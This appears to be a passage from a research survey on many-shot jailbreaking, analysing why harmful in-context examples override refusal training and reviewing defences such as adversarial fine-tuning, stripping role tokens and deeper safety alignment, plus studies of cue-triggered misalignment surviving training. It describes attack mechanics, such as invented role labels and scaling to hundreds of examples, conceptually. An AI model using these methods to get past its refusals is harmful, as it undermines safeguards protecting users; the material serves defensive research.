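| 16 | 0.1 | 0.62 | 1.6 |
| 64 | 0.1 | 0.86 | 6.4 |
| 256 | 0.1 | 0.96 | 25.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.99 | 100 |

Softmax attention behaves like a sum over the first few examples, because each new one takes attention from the rest of the text. As more are added, it behaves more like an average, because the examples mostly take attention from each other. This could explain both the steady drift over the first 16 examples and Llama's peak at 64, and it explains how harmless examples can weaken the effect of harmful ones.

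The limit also applies to the implicit weight update. The rank-one matrix M has size ‖W δA‖ / ‖A(x)‖, so it can't grow indefinitely for a given request. Ordinary training has no such built-in limit. Its steps usually shrink as the loss falls, but a trainer can raise the learning rate or switch to new data. So even if the first few examples in a context act like training steps, the next few hundred can't keep adding steps of the same size.

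A limited shift can still be large enough to override safety training. Suppose the model complies once the shift reaches some threshold. In this illustration, reaching a threshold of 0.7 takes 24 examples, 0.9 takes 90 and 0.99 takes 990, while no number of examples reaches 1 or more. If the threshold is just below 1, a slightly stronger tendency to refuse would make the attack need many more examples or stop it completely. Real models have many heads and layers, and nobody has measured where their thresholds lie, so we can't yet use the limit to tell which models are safe.

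Softmax attention also offers a simpler explanation of the defence. Attention weights depend exponentially on the match scores between tokens, so one example with a high enough score can outweigh hundreds of others. In a context with 256 harmful examples, a refusal would receive half of a head's attention if its score were about 5.6 points higher than theirs. It could score that much higher because of its position, or because of its wording, since the refused question opens with the same words as every question in the attack. This explanation doesn't require an unusually large safety gradient, and anyone with access to the model's attention weights could check it.

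Extending the drift measurements to 256 examples would be another useful test. If the examples' effects add up as a sum, the request's activation should be 16 times as far from its starting point at 256 examples as at 16. In the softmax illustration, it would be only about 1.6 times as far. The existing plot stops at 16 examples, and each context is twice as long as the last, so it is hard to tell whether the shift is growing in proportion to the number of examples or already slowing down.

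## Does a theory of belief updating predict the crossover point?

The weight-update theory doesn't specify how far examples must push a model before it complies. Its main rival, the theory of belief updating, starts from that threshold. A language model learns from text by many kinds of speaker, and it predicts the next word based on which kind seems to be speaking. Examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests are evidence that this speaker complies. The model should start to comply once that evidence outweighs its prior in favour of refusal. The number of examples this takes is the crossover point, N*.

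### Context as evidence

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence. For two competing hypotheses, it reads:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence under the first hypothesis / its probability under the second)

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed that in-context learning follows this rule. A survey, *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), names them as the first to interpret it this way. In their theory, a hidden "concept" governs each training document and determines which words tend to follow which. Biographies, for instance, often go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer the concept from the words so far. A prompt that lists famous people with their nationalities is then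 evidence for the biography concept, so the model completes the next name with a nationality. Its prediction is an average over concepts:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ_c P(answer | c, prompt) × P(c | prompt)

The prompt jumps from one person's nationality to another person's name, which no real biography does. These jumps are unlikely under every concept and may count as evidence for the wrong one. Xie and colleagues prove that the model's predictions still converge on the best answer as examples accumulate, provided that each example carries more information about the right concept than the jumps obscure. Longer examples help because they carry more information. The proof assumes that the model has learned its training distribution perfectly and that this distribution includes the concept behind the prompt.

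They tested the idea on small networks trained on an artificial language with five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. In-context learning failed when the training data contained only one concept or when the prompt used concepts absent from it. Belief updating of this kind selects among behaviours the model has already learned, which is enough for many-shot jailbreaks if the pretraining data included compliant answers to harmful requests.

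Recurrent networks also learned from context in these experiments. With the smallest vocabulary, they reached 95.8% accuracy, compared with 84.7% for the largest transformer. Belief updating therefore does not require attention, unlike the constructions that carry out gradient descent in context.

### Can a long enough prompt elicit any behaviour?

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, applied the same reasoning to safety training. They split a model's probability distribution over texts into a badly behaved part and a well-behaved part:

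P = w P_bad + (1 − w) P_good

Here w is the weight of the bad part before the model reads anything. After a prompt s, the odds of the bad part are

w/(1 − w) × P_bad(s)/P_good(s)

A prompt that is much more likely under the bad part therefore shifts the model towards it. Their main theorem makes three assumptions:

- The weight w is greater than zero.
- The bad part stays bad after every possible prompt. If each sentence has a behaviour score from −1 to +1, the bad part's average score never rises above some negative number g.
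- The two parts stay distinguishable. However much text has come before, the next sentence from the bad part raises log(P_bad/P_good) by more than some fixed amount d on average.

Then for any ε > 0, there is a prompt of

(1/d) × (log(1/w) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

sentences after which the model's average behaviour score is below g + ε.

The required prompt length depends on the logarithm of w, so making bad behaviour much rarer adds little protection. If d is 5, cutting w from one in a million to one in a trillion lengthens the prompt by less than three sentences.

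Wolf and colleagues summarise the theorem as showing that prompts can elicit any behaviour to which a model gives non-zero probability. But the theorem also assumes that the model contains a part that behaves badly whatever it reads, and that each new sentence keeps adding evidence for that part. Language models give at least a tiny probability to almost any text, but neither assumption follows from that. The required prompt could also exceed the context window, and Wolf and colleagues note that limiting prompt length could in theory protect a model.

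The formula for the odds, by contrast, needs no assumptions about how the model works. It follows from the definition of conditional probability, so it holds even for an untrained network, as does the implicit weight update. The theorem is informative because of the claim that the two parts stay distinct.

Wolf and colleagues could not extract the bad part of a real model, so they fine-tuned models to imitate it. For statements related to agreeableness, they estimated that log(1/w)/d was about three sentences for the chat version of Llama 2 13B, close to the length at which the model's behaviour changed. A safety instruction at the start delayed the change by about one sentence. These tests used short statements of opinion and an imitation of the bad part, so they are better evidence for the mechanism than for the exact bound.

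They also considered the case where each sentence adds less evidence than the one before. If the nth sentence adds evidence in proportion to 1/n^η, with η between 0 and 1, the total grows roughly as n^(1−η). This growth is slower than before but still has no limit, so a long enough prompt can overcome any prior odds. If η were greater than 1, the total would have a limit. With η = 2, for example, infinitely many sentences would together add only about 1.64 times as much evidence as the first one, and a behaviour with low enough prior odds would never appear. Whether a long context can always succeed therefore depends on how quickly the added evidence shrinks, which has to be measured.

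### How many examples does it take?

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, turned belief updating into a formula for the whole learning curve. Suppose that an example has probability p₁ under the harmful pattern and p₂ under the ordinary one, and that the patterns have prior probabilities ρ₁ and ρ₂. After n examples, the probability of another such example is

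P(n) = (ρ₁p₁^(n+1) + ρ₂p₂^(n+1)) / (ρ₁p₁^n + ρ₂p₂^n)

Each example multiplies the odds of the harmful pattern by p₁/p₂. If p₁ is 0.9 and p₂ is 0.3, the odds triple with every shot:

| Shots | Probability of the harmful pattern, prior odds 1 in 10,000 | The same, prior odds 1 in 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.000001% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 0.00008% |
| 8 | 40% | 0.007% |
| 12 | 98% | 0.5% |
| 16 | 99.98% | 30% |
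| 20 | Over 99.99% | 97% |

The odds become even when 3^n equals the inverse of the prior odds, which takes about 8.4 shots in the first case and 16.8 in the second. Making the harmful pattern 10,000 times less likely at the start only doubles the number of shots needed, and it shifts the curve to the right without changing its shape.

The crossover point also depends on how much evidence each example provides. If the example had a probability of 0.8 under the ordinary pattern instead of 0.3, each shot would raise the odds by only an eighth, and overcoming prior odds of 1 in 10,000 would take about 78 shots.

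The derivation treats the examples as independent and identical. Real examples vary, and each may carry more or less than one unit of evidence, so the version Arora and colleagues fitted to data multiplies n by an adjustable efficiency constant.

They first trained small transformers on the artificial language that Xie and colleagues had designed, then compared four formulas for the learning curve. Besides their own, these were the power law, the bounded power law and a logistic curve in log n. The errors below are typical errors in the predicted probability, as a share of the average probability:

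| Formula | Error when fitted to the whole curve | Error when fitted to the first 5% and tested on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Power law | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Bounded power law | 2.7% | 11.4% |
| Logistic | 2.7% | 8.1% |
| Bayesian | 2.8% | 4.9% |

All four laws describe a complete curve about equally well. The Bayesian law was best at predicting the rest of the curve from its beginning, which forecasting a jailbreak would require. But this advantage depends on how much of the curve is available. When Arora and colleagues fitted the laws to the first 10% of the curve, the power law did better on the three largest networks.

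On real models, they tested only how well each formula fits a complete curve. They used seven instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and six datasets covering reasoning, personality questions and harmful requests. Average errors ranged from 16.0% for the logistic curve to 16.8% for the power law, with the Bayesian law at 16.3%. Most of the differences were not statistically significant.

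The averages hide a large gap between kinds of data. On yes/no personality questions, the Bayesian law's error for Llama 3.1 405B was at most 1.5%. On harmful requests from HarmBench it was 35%, and for Gemma 2B it was 121%, meaning the typical error was larger than the average probability. The other formulas did about as badly on these two models. One possible reason is that the HarmBench measure was the probability of a fixed compliant opening phrase, which may vary a lot between requests. A formula that closely fits yes/no answers can therefore be a poor guide to compliance with harmful requests, the behaviour that matters most here.

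Arora and colleagues conclude that their results are compatible with belief updating. They "do not claim to have proven that LLMs are Bayesian learners", because formulas with no Bayesian basis fit equally well.

### A formula for the crossover point

In the simple Bayesian law, the hundredth example counts for as much as the first. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, let later examples count for less. They also include the effect of steering. Their formula for the log odds of the demonstrated behaviour is

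log odds = a m + b + γ N^(1−β)

- N is the number of examples.
- b is the log of the prior odds, so it is negative for a behaviour that the model normally avoids.
- γ sets the strength of the evidence.
- β is the discount exponent. If it is 0, every example counts equally, while larger values make later ones count for less.
- m is the strength of the steering, and a is its effect per unit.

The logistic function turns the log odds into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−log odds)). An intermediate equation in the paper has the sign reversed, but the paper's final formula is the one given here.

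At the crossover point, the demonstrated behaviour and its alternative are equally likely, so the log odds are zero. Solving for N gives

N* = [−(a m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−β))

Take γ = 1, β = 0.5 and no steering. If b is −8, which means prior odds of about 1 in 3,000, then N* is 8² = 64. If b is −16, or about 1 in 9 million, N* is 16² = 256. The probabilities along the way are:

| Examples | Probability if b = −8 | Probability if b = −16 |
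|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03% | 0.00001% |
| 16 | 1.8% | 0.0006% |
| 64 | 50% | 0.03% |
| 144 | 98% | 1.8% |
| 256 | 99.97% | 50% |
| 400 | Over 99.99% | 98% |

With the discount, doubling b quadruples the number of examples needed instead of doubling it. With b = −16, a tester who stopped at 64 examples would see almost no sign of the behaviour, even though the evidence would already be half of what the crossover requires.

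Steering moves the crossover point by changing the starting odds. If a is 2 and b is −8, steering towards the behaviour with m = 1 reduces N* from 64 to 36, and steering away from it with m = −1 raises N* to 100.

The forecast is very sensitive to β. With γ = 1 and b = −8, N* is 32 if β is 0.4 and 181 if β is 0.6. For b = −16, the same values of β give about 102 and 1,024. In an actual fit, a change in γ would offset part of a change in β, but only near the context lengths the researchers had measured.

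### How well does it predict?

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on Llama-3.1-8B, using questions that ask whether the model would make a given statement. Each of their five datasets describes a persona, such as a psychopathic one or one that believes life has no meaning. "Yes" fits the persona on half the questions and "no" on the other half, so a model can't match the persona by always giving the same answer. The contexts held 0 to 128 examples of answers that fit the persona.

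For each dataset, they measured the average probability of such an answer at 25 context lengths and 29 steering strengths. They then fitted a, b, γ and β to most of these averages and predicted the rest. Averaged over the five datasets, the correlation between predictions and measurements was 0.98. For the crossover points, it was 0.97.

The formula also worked on other models and tasks, though not always equally well:

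| Test | Correlation for probabilities | Correlation for crossover points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, same personas | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B, same personas | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.98 | Not reported |
| Sentiment task with three reversed labels | 0.96 | Not reported |
| Traits that models already tend to show | 0.87 | Not reported |

The 70-billion-parameter model started to match a persona after a few examples, substantially faster than the smaller models. This agrees with the larger exponents that Anil and colleagues found for larger models on similar questions.

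The correlations show that a four-number formula can summarise hundreds of measurements. Each round of testing held out two or three neighbouring steering strengths, but the fit still included every context length, up to 128 examples, at the other strengths for the same persona and model. The formula therefore mostly predicted how known curves shift when steering changes. A developer would want to predict behaviour in long contexts from a fit to short ones, or to predict the crossover point of a behaviour that has not been measured, but Bigelow and colleagues did not test either kind of forecast.

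A high correlation also doesn't guarantee accurate crossover points. If every predicted N* were twice the true one, the correlation would still be 1. Many of the measured probabilities are close to 0 or 1, and any S-shaped curve that rises in roughly the right place will match those.

The behaviour was unusually easy to measure, because a one-token answer to a yes/no question shows whether the model has adopted the persona. Compliance with a harmful request is harder to measure because it can take many forms. All but one of the models had fewer than 10 billion parameters. The formula describes averages over 100 contexts, so the crossover in any particular context may come earlier or later.

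### Where does the discount come from?

Bayes' rule with independent examples gives β = 0. Bigelow and colleagues introduced the discount because Anil and colleagues, among others, had measured a power law. Suppose the NLL of the nth example, above its floor, is C n^(−α). Adding this up over N examples gives approximately

C N^(1−α) / (1 − α)

This total replaces evidence that grows in proportion to N. The discount exponent β is then the power law's exponent α, and γ absorbs the constants. Both β and γ are free parameters in the fits. So belief updating explains why prior odds and evidence add together, but not why later examples count for less.

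The finished formula doesn't give the power law either. Well past the crossover, the NLL of the demonstrated answer is approximately e^(−log odds). With b = −8, γ = 1 and β = 0.5, the NLL falls from 0.13 at 100 examples to 0.0003 at 256, and it continues to fall faster than any power law. This is hard to detect by fitting probabilities, because 99% and 99.97% look almost the same on a graph, but it would be clear in measurements of NLL.

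The log odds between "yes" and "no" must also have an upper limit, set by the weights, because Llama and Qwen rescale their final activation to a standard size before they turn it into probabilities. That limit may lie too far beyond the crossover to matter in practice. But the formula lets the log odds grow forever whenever β is below 1, so it can't show whether there are behaviours that no context is long enough to produce.

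### Do language models follow Bayes' rule?

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tested this more directly. Suppose a model reads the results of 50 patients in a drug trial and predicts the result of another patient. It could also invent results for some of the remaining patients, add them to its context and then predict that same patient's result. The invented results contain no new information, so the prediction, averaged over many repetitions, should stay the same. Statisticians call this the martingale property, and any Bayesian learner has it if the order of the data doesn't matter.

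Falck and colleagues ran three experiments with simple artificial data on models including Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The property held when the models generated short sequences, but their predictions drifted over longer ones. The models' uncertainty also did not shrink with more data as Bayes' rule requires. The researchers conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

Their result is strong evidence against exact updating on independent examples. Order effects are also evidence against it, because exact updating multiplies the examples' likelihoods, and the order of multiplication doesn't change the result. Even the small transformers that Xie and colleagues trained on artificial concepts varied in accuracy by 10 to 40% when the same four examples appeared in different orders.

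A looser version of the theory can account for the order of examples. A Bayesian learner that allowed for the speaker changing partway through a text would give recent examples more weight, because they are better evidence about the current speaker. This could explain why Chen and colleagues' refusal example worked much better after the request than before the attack. It could also explain why the written warning and reminder protected Claude 2.0, since any text can be evidence about the kind of speaker who will answer.

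This flexibility makes the theory harder to test. In Dai and Patel's experiment, adding harmless examples affected different models differently. If a fully compliant speaker and an ordinary assistant are equally likely to answer harmless questions, these examples should have no effect. If the alternative to the ordinary assistant is a speaker who mostly discusses harmful subjects, harmless examples are evidence against that speaker and should weaken the attack. Each result is consistent with some set of hypotheses, but to predict the results, we would have to specify the hypotheses and their probabilities in advance.

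### One process at two levels?

Belief updating and weight updating look like very different theories, but simple versions of them can predict nearly the same crossover. The following toy calculation shows why. Let z be the log odds that a model complies, and p the corresponding probability. With the numbers used earlier, Bayes' rule adds log 3 to z for each harmful example. A step of gradient descent on the NLL of the compliant answer adds η(1 − p), where η is the learning rate. If we set η to log 3 and start both at odds of 1 in 10,000, the probabilities of compliance are:

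| Shots | Belief updating | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 8 | 40% | 33% |
| 12 | 98% | 78% |
| 16 | 99.98% | 88% |

As long as compliance is unlikely, 1 − p is close to 1, so both methods add almost the same amount with each shot. Belief updating crosses 50% after 8.4 shots and gradient descent after about 9. The two diverge only later, because gradient descent slows as its error shrinks. Its NLL eventually falls as 1/n, a power law with exponent 1, whereas the NLL under belief updating falls exponentially.

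Anil and colleagues' power laws therefore seem to favour gradient descent. However, averaging over many requests could also turn exponential declines into a power law. Researchers would need to follow individual requests well past their crossover points to tell the two toy models apart. Even then, giving later evidence less weight or changing the learning rate could make either model fit the other's curve.

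The steering results don't distinguish between the theories either. Bigelow and colleagues found that the effects of steering and examples on the log odds add together, and they interpret steering as a change in the prior. But they derive steering's effect by assuming that the model represents a concept as a direction in its activations and reads it off with a logistic function. If examples also move the activation along that direction, their effects will add to those of steering, whether the shift represents evidence or a simulated training step.

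Bigelow and colleagues use the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between what a system does, the algorithm it uses and the physical mechanism that carries it out. Belief updating could describe what a model does, with something like gradient descent as the algorithm. Cheng and colleagues' proof covers a special case, in which gradient steps approach the best possible predictions, which are those of Bayes' rule. For that task, belief updating and gradient descent describe the same computation at different levels.

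Whether this is also true of language models is not yet known. The experiments described here do not separate the two processes, and the departures from Bayes' rule and from gradient descent suggest that neither theory is exact. Forecasting the crossover point may not require an answer, because under either theory it depends mainly on how unlikely compliance is at the start and how much each example changes the odds. Refusal training could protect a model by lowering the initial odds of compliance or by reducing the effect of each example, but these protections would hold up very differently as contexts grow.

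## What does refusal training change?

Suppose training has taught a model to refuse every harmful request that arrives on its own. The training may only have made the model unlikely to comply before it sees any examples, or it may also have made compliance harder to learn from examples. We can't tell which by testing the model on single requests, because the two possibilities differ only in how the model responds as examples accumulate.

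Anil and colleagues tested what training changes by fitting their power law, NLL = C n^(−α) + K, at several stages of training. They started with the ordinary supervised and reinforcement training that turns a base model into an assistant. C rose during this training, so harmful answers started out less likely. The exponent α did not fall, and K did not shift significantly, so harmful examples took effect about as fast after training as before.

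They then trained models directly against the attack. In the supervised version, they trained models to give harmless answers after up to ten harmful examples and tested them with up to 30. In the reinforcement learning version, they trained Claude Instant, a smaller Anthropic model, on attacks of up to ten examples in place of the usual harmlessness prompts. Both versions raised C and left α almost unchanged. Using attacks for as many as half of the reinforcement learning prompts made no qualitative difference.

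Before this training, examples of harmless answers in the context made further harmless answers more likely. After enough training, these examples no longer had any effect, because the model already gave harmless answers without them. The model still learned harmful behaviour from harmful examples in its context.

### Why a higher intercept only delays failure

Take a model with C = 4, α = 0.5 and K = 0, and compare three changes that training might make. The table gives the probability of the harmful answer:

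| Effect of training | 16 examples | 256 examples | 4,096 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 78% | 94% |
| C doubles to 8 | 14% | 61% | 88% |
| α halves to 0.25 | 14% | 37% | 61% |
| K rises to 5 | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.6% |

At 16 examples, doubling C and halving α work equally well, and the difference appears only in longer tests. Neither prevents the failure when K is zero, because the NLL still falls towards zero, but halving α delays it much longer. With K at 5, the probability can never exceed 0.7%. Anil and colleagues conclude that an effective solution has to lower α, ideally to almost zero, or raise K.

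A higher C delays the attack for longer when α is smaller. A context window of 1 million tokens is about 250 times as long as a typical one from early 2023. To keep a full window as safe as before, C would have to rise 16-fold if α is 0.5, but only 1.7-fold if α is 0.1. Anil and colleagues accept that raising C might be enough for a product with a fixed context limit, but they also found that combining the attack with other jailbreaks can lower C again, which cancels some of the delay.

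### What happens to the suppressed behaviour?

Arora and colleagues studied this in small transformers (8 to 114 million parameters) that they trained on Xie and colleagues' artificial language. The training text came in equal amounts from five hidden sources, or concepts. As a stand-in for safety training, they then trained the models further on text from only one source. Their Bayesian law separately estimates each source's prior and how well the model predicts that source's text.

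Small amounts of supervised training changed the prior strongly but left the models' knowledge of each source mostly intact. Once training passed a certain amount, nearly all the prior weight moved abruptly to the favoured source. Larger models needed more training to reach that point. With far more data, the models also became worse at predicting the other four sources. The amount of data needed to stop examples from reviving an unwanted source grew with model size.

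Direct preference optimisation (DPO) had a broader effect, changing how well the models predicted all five sources. It even made them worse at predicting the source it was supposed to favour. This can happen because DPO rewards a gap between the probabilities of the preferred and rejected texts, and the gap can widen while both probabilities fall.

These results rely on estimates of the prior and the knowledge from a fitted curve, and the fit got worse with training. The Bayesian law's typical error rose from 2.8% before the extra training to 7.0% after supervised training and 8.5% after DPO. The other formulas fit about as badly. The estimates are therefore least reliable for the heavily trained models, where distinguishing the prior from the knowledge matters most.

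Arora and colleagues compared a real model, Llama 3.1 8B, before and after Meta's instruction training. The trained version had a lower prior for harmful answers and for three undesirable personality traits. With enough examples, though, the fitted weight on the unsafe behaviour approached its maximum in both versions. They conclude that instruction training of this kind "merely modifies the prior over tasks and not task knowledge", possibly because it uses so little computing compared with the original training. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of refusal training, because Meta's training taught the model many other things too.

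The pattern appears even in tasks simpler than language. *Polynomial Regression as a Task for Understanding In-context Learning* (2024) describes a small transformer that predicts points on curves. The researchers fine-tuned it to cap its predictions at a threshold, then gave it examples that exceeded the cap. The model exceeded the cap more often as the number of these examples in its context grew.

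### Can training flatten the curve?

Ackerman and Panickssery report the clearest evidence that it can. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on about 4,000 texts. Some were attacks that contained 8 to 65 harmful examples and ended in a refusal or, for the insults, a polite answer. Others were ordinary conversations and number puzzles, which they included to preserve the model's other abilities. In half of the attacks, made-up labels replaced the special role tokens.

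The made-up labels matter because of a second defence, input cleaning, in which the company running the model strips those special tokens from whatever a user submits. An attacker then has to invent substitutes. Ackerman and Panickssery tested both defences with 48 harmful examples, or 28 for the third set of questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged this share of the answers inappropriate:

| Test set | No defence | Input cleaning | Fine-tuning | Both |
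|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, set 1 | 44% | 1% | 2% | 2% |
| Harmful questions, set 2 | 29% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Harmful questions, set 3 | 21% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Insults | 96% | 73% | 0% | 1% |

Sets 2 and 3 came from different sources than the training data, so the protection was not limited to questions like those in training. The slope of the NLL curve on the insults also changed, from −0.013 to a nearly flat +0.001. On set 1, the curve was still falling after fine-tuning, with a slope of −0.011. The paper's untested projection that the model would start to fail at about 256 examples is based on that slope.

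The fine-tuning had small side effects. The fine-tuned model did as well as the original on a puzzle solvable only by learning from examples, and it refused fewer harmless requests. But in long ordinary conversations, the judges chose the original model's answers more often. On one set of real chats, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the original's answers 53% of the time and the fine-tuned model's 22%.

Unlike the 2024 training, this training flattened the slope. Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the flattening to the made-up labels, without which the fine-tuned model did not generalise beyond its training set. They also trained on much longer attacks than the 2024 training used. They tested only up to 48 examples, which is within the range of lengths seen in training, while Anil and colleagues tested contexts up to three times as long as those they trained on. The two results may therefore be compatible,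 since training could flatten the curve over the lengths it covers and leave it falling at longer ones.

On set 2, the slope after fine-tuning was positive, at +0.010, so each additional harmful example made a harmful answer less likely. This suggests that the model had learned to treat a long run of harmful answers as a signal to refuse, because a model that had only become unable to learn the behaviour should have a flat curve. The learned refusal is useful, but an attack that looked different might not trigger it.

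### From short attacks to long ones

Developers can't train on every possible context length, so it matters whether protection extends beyond the lengths used in training. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, used in-context learning theory to address this. They considered a one-layer model with linear attention that solves regression problems from N ordinary examples, followed by M examples that an attacker has altered to cause the largest possible error. Training on altered examples gives a model whose error has an upper bound, and the part of that bound that depends on the attack's length is proportional to

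N² × M_test² / M_train⁴

Here M_train is the number of altered examples in training, and M_test is the number in the later attack. Training on 10 altered examples and attacking with 100 gives the same value as training on 20 and attacking with 400. The required training length therefore grows only with the square root of the attack's length.

Fu and colleagues tested the prediction on five open models with a different kind of attack, which appends an optimised string of tokens to a harmful request. Training on strings of 20 tokens cut the attacks' success by at least 30% for strings up to 120 tokens long. When training and testing used the same attack, its success rate correlated strongly (above 0.7) with the ratio √M_test / M_train on all five models. With attacks the models had not been trained against, the correlation was often weak or absent, in some cases because training had brought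 the success rate close to zero.

This is encouraging for theory, but it probably doesn't apply to many-shot jailbreaks. The proof assumes that the altered examples don't outgrow the ordinary ones. In a many-shot jailbreak, harmful examples make up nearly all of the context, and their number grows as the attack gets longer. The attacks in the experiments were also short, since 120 tokens is about the length of a single example in Ackerman and Panickssery's projection.

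Other researchers train models on whole conversations in which a user works towards a harmful request over several turns. *MTSA* (2025) reports that three rounds of such training on a 7-billion-parameter model cut the success rates of two multi-turn attacks not used in training from 43.5% to 12.5% and from 57.5% to 19.5%. *X-Teaming* (2025) used 14,000 conversations to train Llama 3.1 8B. The paper's own attack then succeeded 22.6% of the time, compared with 80.5% on a model trained on a general mix of data and 49.1% on one trained with an earlier safety dataset.

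The new dataset did not protect better than the earlier one against every attack. Averaged over two multi-turn attacks, the success rates were 20.8% with the new data and 29.0% with the old. If these are simple averages, the second attack succeeded about 19% of the time with the new data and 9% with the old. Training seems to protect best against attacks like those it includes. These figures are success rates at fixed settings, so they don't show whether the training changed the slope or only the starting point.

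Some defences act while the model is running. Chen and colleagues add a refusal example after the request, while other methods change the model's activations at every token. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) compared activation changes with a written safety instruction at the start of the input, using four jailbreaks that do not rely on many examples. The instruction worked about as well in short contexts, but the activation changes also remained effective in long ones. This makes sense if attention spreads more thinly over a longer context, which would weaken an instruction but not a change applied at every token. Changing activations is not yet a general solution, because when Ackerman and Panickssery tried several kinds of steering against many-shot attacks, each was either too weak to help or disrupted the model's ordinary use of its context.

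### Are refusals only a few words deep?

One explanation for the unchanged slope is that refusal training alters very little of the model. In 2024, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that it mainly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens of an answer, a pattern they call shallow safety alignment. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025), Bach, Nguyen and colleagues measured this pattern in Llama models using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two models assign the same probability to every possible next token. The divergence between the base model and its safety-trained version fell from about 1.8 at the start of an answer to about 0.5 later on.

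Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, offer a reason why refusal training mainly teaches a model to start refusing. A base model rarely opens with a refusal, but it readily continues one once an answer has begun with an apology. Training changes the score of each correct token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. If the opening word of a refusal has a probability of 0.01 and a later word has 0.95, the opening word's score changes about 20 times as much.

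The imbalance is milder in practice than in this example. Lyu and colleagues' proof assumes that the later tokens are almost certain, but in the two Llama base models they measured, the exact next token of a refusal had a probability of only around 0.5. They note that this is high for ordinary prose, which allows many wordings. But at 0.5, training still pushes the later tokens half as strongly as it can, so the effect probably explains only part of the pattern.

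Shallow refusals would make many-shot attacks easier, because the examples would only need to make a compliant opening likely and the model would then continue to comply. This fits Arora and colleagues' finding that the suppressed knowledge remains, but it doesn't show how many examples are needed to change the opening.

Shallowness also complicates the evidence about slopes, which comes from the NLL of whole answers. Suppose each token in a 200-token harmful answer has a probability of one half, for a total NLL of 139. If training cuts the first token's probability to 0.0001, the model will almost never begin this answer, but the total rises only to 147. The other 199 tokens dominate the curve, and their NLL mostly reflects how quickly the model picks up the subject and style of the examples. An unchanged slope could therefore hide a real change in how quickly the model starts to comply,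 and a flatter slope could exaggerate one. Measuring the opening tokens separately would settle how much that speed has changed.

Several newer methods extend safety training further into the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a staged version of DPO whose total suppression of harmful text was about three times that of standard DPO. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, average suppression rose from 3.3 to 9.0. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains the model to write an assessment of the conversation before it decides. The training's effect is spread over the assessment and is strongest around the decision.

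However, training that affects the whole answer does not necessarily help a model resist a long context. Making every token of a harmful answer less likely raises the answer's NLL, but this could again raise only the intercept. An assessment written after 500 harmful examples also depends on those examples, because the model reads them first.

### Misbehaviour that waits for a cue

A model can also pass ordinary safety tests and still misbehave when its input contains a particular cue. Earlier work had found that fine-tuning a model on narrow harmful data, such as code with deliberate security holes, can cause broad misbehaviour, including dangerous advice on unrelated subjects. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested three ways to prevent or repair this, and each left some misbehaviour that a cue could trigger.

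Mixing in harmless data hid the most misalignment on ordinary test questions. When 20% of the training data was insecure code and the rest was harmless conversation, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of these questions. The rate rose to 22.3% when an instruction asked for the answer as a Python string, which resembled the insecure training data. For GPT-4.1, the rate rose from under 2.1% to 31.2%.

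Another method, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction during training that makes a bad behaviour seem acceptable, so that the model is less likely to show it elsewhere. GPT-4.1 models trained this way to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions behaved badly on other questions when the prompt included the instruction again. The rate of bad behaviour was 21.6% if another model had written the training answers and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them.

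The remaining method, further training on harmless conversations, is the closest to refusal training, but the evidence here is weaker. After 10,000 such conversations, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with the coding cue, which was ten times the rate without it but still very low. Dubiński and colleagues also cite a larger experiment at Anthropic, in which safety training removed misbehaviour from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests where the model acted as an agent. In both experiments, the models had first learned to misbehave through deliberate or accidental bad training. Refusal training usually suppresses behaviour learned from ordinary text, so these results show that misbehaviour can survive training in some contexts, but not how often this happens.

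A model may not have a single intercept for many-shot jailbreaks, because its starting odds of compliance can differ between a chat, a block of code and an agent's log. Training that raised the intercept in one format may have done little in another. A jailbreak in the less affected format would then need far fewer examples than a forecast based on ordinary chats suggests.

### What would count as removing the vulnerability?

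To show that a training method withstands long contexts, experiments would have to find that harmful answers stop becoming more likely as examples accumulate, or that their probability levels off at an acceptably low value. A higher intercept alone is not enough. The theory of belief updating leads to the same requirement, because if the evidence keeps growing without limit, a lower prior only postpones the crossover.

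The tests would also have to go well beyond the training lengths. A model trained on up to 65 examples should be tested on hundreds or thousands, up to the full context window available to its users. Formal guarantees also weaken with length. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) starts with a method that guarantees safety with probability p on each turn of a conversation. Multiplying the guarantees gives p^k after k turns, so 95% per turn falls to 36% after 20 turns. The paper then replaces p with a higher number, β, when safe behaviour tends to persist from turn to turn. With β at 99%, the guarantee is 82% after 20 turns but only 37% after 100.

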